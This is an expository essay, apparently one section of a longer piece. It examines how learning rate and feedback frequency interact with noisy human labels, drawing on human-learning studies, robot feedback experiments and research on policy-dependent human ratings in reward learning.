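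The learner that updates every time with α = 2/19 again matches the one that waits, since its lag is also 8.5δ. Unlike the waiting learner's lag, though, its lag doesn't grow between reports. In this model, some smaller step always does at least as well as waiting. Near the break-even drift of 0.06σ, both learners with α = 0.5 have a mean squared error of about 0.34σ², and a learner that updates every time with α = 0.2 has about half that.

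For slow drift, the best fraction is approximately

$$\alpha \approx \left(\frac{4\,\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Suppose people prefer concise answers to detailed ones about half the time, and changes in the policy's answers move that share by 10 percentage points over 4,400 labels, which was Anthropic's weekly number in 2022. Each label counts as 0 or 1, so σ is 0.5. The best α is then about 0.002, which is like averaging the last 1,000 labels. If 60% of the labels are random, the recorded share moves by only 4 points, and the best average covers about 1,800 labels. The learner should therefore average over more labels when they are noisier, but it can still update after each one.

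A learner that averages its whole history adapts slowly to sudden changes. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a share price that scatters around $10 with a variance of $1 and then jumps to $20 after about 20 days. A learner that corrects a fixed fraction α of each error does well before the jump and badly just after it. Ignoring the daily noise, it gets within $1 of the new price in four days if α = 0.5 and in 22 days if α = 0.1. A learner that averages the whole history takes about 180 days.

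### What sets the fraction in gradient training

Gradient descent on squared error follows the same rule. The gradient of $\tfrac12(m-x)^2$ with respect to the estimate $m$ is $m - x$, so a step with learning rate α moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the observation $x$. With a batch of $k$ examples, the estimate moves towards their mean instead.

Preference labels need a small adjustment. Let $u$ be the difference between two scores, $p$ the probability the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first answer, and $y$ the label, which is 1 if the annotator chose that answer and 0 otherwise. With learning rate η, a step on one label adds $\eta(y-p)$ to $u$. Close to the right value, each step removes a fraction $\eta p(1-p)$ of the error. A batch of $B$ labels adds noise with variance $\eta^2 p(1-p)/B$. If η is small, the lasting variance is therefore

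$$\mathrm{Var}(u) \approx \frac{\eta}{2B}$$

Halving the learning rate and doubling the batch size have the same effect on this variance. Random labels do not increase it much, but when 60% of labels are random, a score difference of 1 shrinks to 0.37, as in the earlier example. To keep the fluctuations equally small relative to the difference, a developer would need about one-seventh of the learning rate or a batch about seven times larger. Rolnick and colleagues similarly found that larger batches and lower learning rates both helped image classifiers as label noise increased.

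In a real network, a label changes weights that affect many other pairs, so labels on different prompts can correct one another even if nobody labels the same pair twice. A rare kind of answer benefits less from this.

Several training choices can make a gradient-trained model behave like a person who follows the latest result. The simplest is a high learning rate with small batches. Training repeatedly on the same batch has the same effect but is harder to notice. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves the estimate 1% of the way towards the batch's mean, but 100 steps move it 63% of the way. Training a fresh model on only the newest labels is equivalent to a learning rate of α = 1.

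Keeping old labels has the opposite effect. When Anthropic added a week's labels to all its earlier ones, the new labels made up about 3% of the total, as if α were 0.03. A learning rate that falls as 1/n gives the plain average of all $n$ observations without storing any of them, but that average can no longer follow later changes.

*Human-in-the-loop* (Wang, Xu and Jones, 2025) describes an automatic controller that adjusts a system, such as a building's heating, by a fixed amount after each label. The controller makes a small random change to the current setting and asks the user whether things are better than at the previous step. If the user says yes, the controller moves the setting by the fixed amount in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves the setting by the same amount in the opposite direction. The user's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so some are wrong.

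The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected error shrinks to a limit above zero that depends partly on the size of the random changes and on how slowly the system responds. In 20 simulated runs, a slow system overshot the target further and fluctuated more around it than a fast one. A user of the slow system judges conditions that still reflect earlier settings, much as annotators may judge the outputs of an old policy. The delay before some effects appear is therefore a reason to wait, separate from any benefit of averaging.

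### How well the model describes people

A newsvendor who orders whatever customers wanted yesterday has α = 1, and a smaller α can describe milder demand chasing. If the students managing stock had a roughly constant α that was too large, reports covering longer periods would reduce their error variance by an amount proportional to σ². That would fit the finding that daily reports did the most harm when demand varied most.

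However, people do not always use a constant fraction. In *Scaling prediction errors to reward variability benefits error-driven learning in humans*, 31 participants predicted variable rewards, and a constant learning rate best described only three of them. A model whose learning rate changed with experience fitted the group much better. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* tested 96 people on quantities that changed abruptly. An ideal learner raises its rate after a change and then lowers it again, and people also adjusted theirs. Their estimates correlated with the best possible estimates at 0.96 for magnitudes and 0.80 for probabilities.

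People can therefore average well in some tasks. People who aimed their eyes at a bar on a screen did not overreact to single results either. The important difference between learners seems to be their effective α in a given task, and people have less control over theirs than developers have over a learning rate. A manager can decide to look at last month's figures as well as today's, but may still give today's too much weight.

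Noise can also change what people try. The model leaves this out because its observations don't depend on what the learner does. In *Learning in noise*, Gureckis and Love (2009) gave people a task in which the option that gave the highest reward at first was the worst in the long run. Noise in the rewards sometimes improved their performance by encouraging them to explore. Noise in the cues about the current state of the task did much more harm than an equal amount of noise in the rewards. A learner's α cannot account for this because it describes only how the learner interprets results, not how it chooses what to do next.

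### Robot arms with a teacher that corrects mistakes

*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) varied how often a teacher gave feedback to simulated robot arms as they learned to reach a target. After each action, the teacher (a program) had a fixed probability of giving feedback, which ranged from 0 to 0.99 across agents. When the feedback indicated that an action had moved the hand away from the target, the agent undid it and tried another. The feedback guided the agent's exploration without changing its reward. The researchers trained 20 agents at each of 11 frequencies.

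They used two, four or seven joints of two robots, the small humanoid NAO and a KUKA industrial arm. The table shows the change in failure rate, in percentage points, relative to agents that received no feedback. Negative numbers mean fewer failures, and a dash means no significant difference. "Early" is the first stage of training that the researchers compared, and "best" is the lowest failure rate in the whole run.

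| Arm | Early, feedback on half of actions | Early, feedback on 99% | Best, feedback on half of actions | Best, feedback on 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | −21.4 | −19.9 | −4.0 | −4.2 |
| NAO, 4 joints | −33.8 | −49.8 | – | +3.2 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | – | +11.2 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | −23.3 | +11.4 | – | +2.1 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | −6.4 | +8.8 | −6.9 | −1.8 |

No feedback frequency was best at every stage. Feedback on half of the actions did no significant harm at any stage on any arm, but almost constant feedback could be very harmful for a time. When the fastest agents with the seven-joint arm had reduced their failure rate to 10%, agents with feedback on 99% of their actions failed 81 percentage points more often than those with none. The agents with 99% feedback later overtook the agents without feedback.

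Harnack and colleagues suggest that the teacher made the task too easy. An agent whose mistakes are almost always undone rarely encounters bad positions, so it hasn't learned to recover from them by the time it is tested without the teacher. Overreaction to noise is an unlikely explanation. The teacher could be wrong, since an arm must sometimes move away from a target to reach it, but the researchers added no random errors.

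To check this, they measured how much the teacher reduced the failure rate of an untrained agent. With the best early frequencies, 78% to 95% of its failures remained, and frequencies that prevented many more tended to be harmful. On the two-joint KUKA arm, agents learned quickly at first and also did well later when they received feedback on none of their actions, then on half, and finally on 99%. But the researchers chose when to switch frequencies after seeing the results for constant ones, so a developer with a new task could not simply copy the schedule.

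### Asking for comparisons less often

A second experiment, *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), used comparisons, which are closer to preference labels. It trained simulated and real robots to reach goals such as stacking blocks or crossing a maze. A person sees two states the robot has reached and picks the one closer to the goal. A network trained on these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula then selects promising states for the robot to explore from. The policy learns from the robot's own movements by treating whatever state the robot reached as if it had been the goal, so a person's wrong choice affects where the robot explores but not which movements count as successful.

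In a simulated building with four rooms, the researchers asked for comparisons every 1, 15, 100 or 500 attempts. When they asked more often, the robot succeeded after fewer movements but used more labels. Asking for five comparisons at a time worked about as well as asking for 20 or 100, while asking for only one was clearly worse. This resembles the averaging model, in which the first few observations reduce the error most, though the researchers suggest the extra comparisons mostly repeated the same information.

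Torne and colleagues also tested a version without the network that learned from the comparisons. Between questions, the robot in this version used the state the person had last picked. It needed more labels at every frequency they compared, and it failed in two of four runs with questions every 100 attempts and in three of four with questions every 500. A single choice becomes outdated as the robot reaches new rooms, but the network could use old choices to judge states that nobody had compared.

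In a separate test, the researchers added random errors to the simulated person's distance estimates. The robot still reached the goal but took longer. Maximising a reward model's scores may be more sensitive to such errors, because of overoptimisation. In another task, the method worked with 2,678 labels from 109 untrained volunteers, and did better than with simulated labels.

Neither robot experiment isolates the effect of the update interval, because more frequent feedback also meant more feedback in total. The students in the stock experiment, by contrast, all received the same demand figures in batches of different sizes. The robot results are therefore evidence about how often to ask for help, but only indirect evidence about how to group a fixed number of noisy labels.

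### Raters who respond to the current policy

The averaging model assumes that a rater would judge the same output the same way tomorrow. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that this can be wrong. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog first made two bad, two "alright" or two good attempts. On the third attempt, the dog always took the alright route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. People rated each step from −50 to 50.

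| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the first step on the third attempt |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three cases, but people rewarded it after bad behaviour and punished it otherwise. They seem to have used the rating to tell the dog whether it was improving. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

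$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average expected from that state under the current policy π. If three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 for a dog that nearly always takes the worst route and about −5 for one that nearly always takes the best. The formula does not fit the ratings perfectly. It predicts a rating near zero for a dog that repeats its usual route, but people gave it −18.3.

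The learning method COACH treats a rating as a direction for changing behaviour, so any praise makes an action more likely. An older method, TAMER, treats ratings as measurements of how good an action is and moves its estimate towards each new one. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes COACH's model of feedback as policy-dependent and TAMER's as policy-independent.

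MacGlashan and colleagues made the older method fail on a real robot. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and the rewards added up to a high value. Later they rewarded it once for staying still when a second object was also present. This single reward was lower than the method's estimate, so it lowered the estimate, and the robot drove forward. The trainer had made no mistake, but the reward discouraged the behavior it was meant to encourage.

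With COACH, a trainer taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the method worked. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so it would make 6 to 24 more decisions before a rating arrived. COACH applied each rating to the decision six steps earlier and, more weakly, to those before it. If it had applied ratings to the latest action, frequent updates would often have reinforced the wrong one.

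When raters judge improvement, their old ratings become unreliable as the learner improves, and averaging cannot fix this. Trainers of bad dogs gave the alright route +9.8, but that rating does not describe what people want from a dog that has since learned the best route. In the model, this is drift that the learner causes by improving. Comparisons between two outputs should suffer less, because each output serves as a standard for the other, and OpenAI found no clear change in its annotators' preferences during its 2020 summarisation project. Thumbs-up ratings of a single answer are closer to the dog experiment, since users may expect more as a model gets better.

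Several earlier studies found that human trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which could mean that they are tired or that the agent no longer needs praise. A learner that treats silence as a neutral rating would not distinguish between these cases. People who receive feedback also have bodily reactions to it, which have no equivalent in gradient descent. *Relationship between feedback frequency and task performance* examines heart rate as a link between how often people get feedback and how well they perform.

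### An experiment that would compare both learners

No published experiment appears to have varied feedback frequency and noise for both people and gradient-trained models on the same task. Lurie and Swaminathan varied the frequency of reports and the variability of demand, but only for people. Torne and colleagues varied frequency and noise for an artificial learner, but in separate tests, so their results do not show whether noise changes the best frequency.

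A direct test could give people and a simple gradient-trained learner the same series of demand figures, either one at a time or in groups of six, at two levels of noise, keeping the total number of figures the same. If people use an α of about 0.5, waiting for six figures should reduce their error variance by four times as much when σ doubles. The artificial learner should show the same pattern with a learning rate of 0.5, but with a rate of 0.1, waiting should make it do worse early on. Participants would need to state their estimate of average demand after each report so that the researchers could calculate α from the estimates instead of inferring it from orders.
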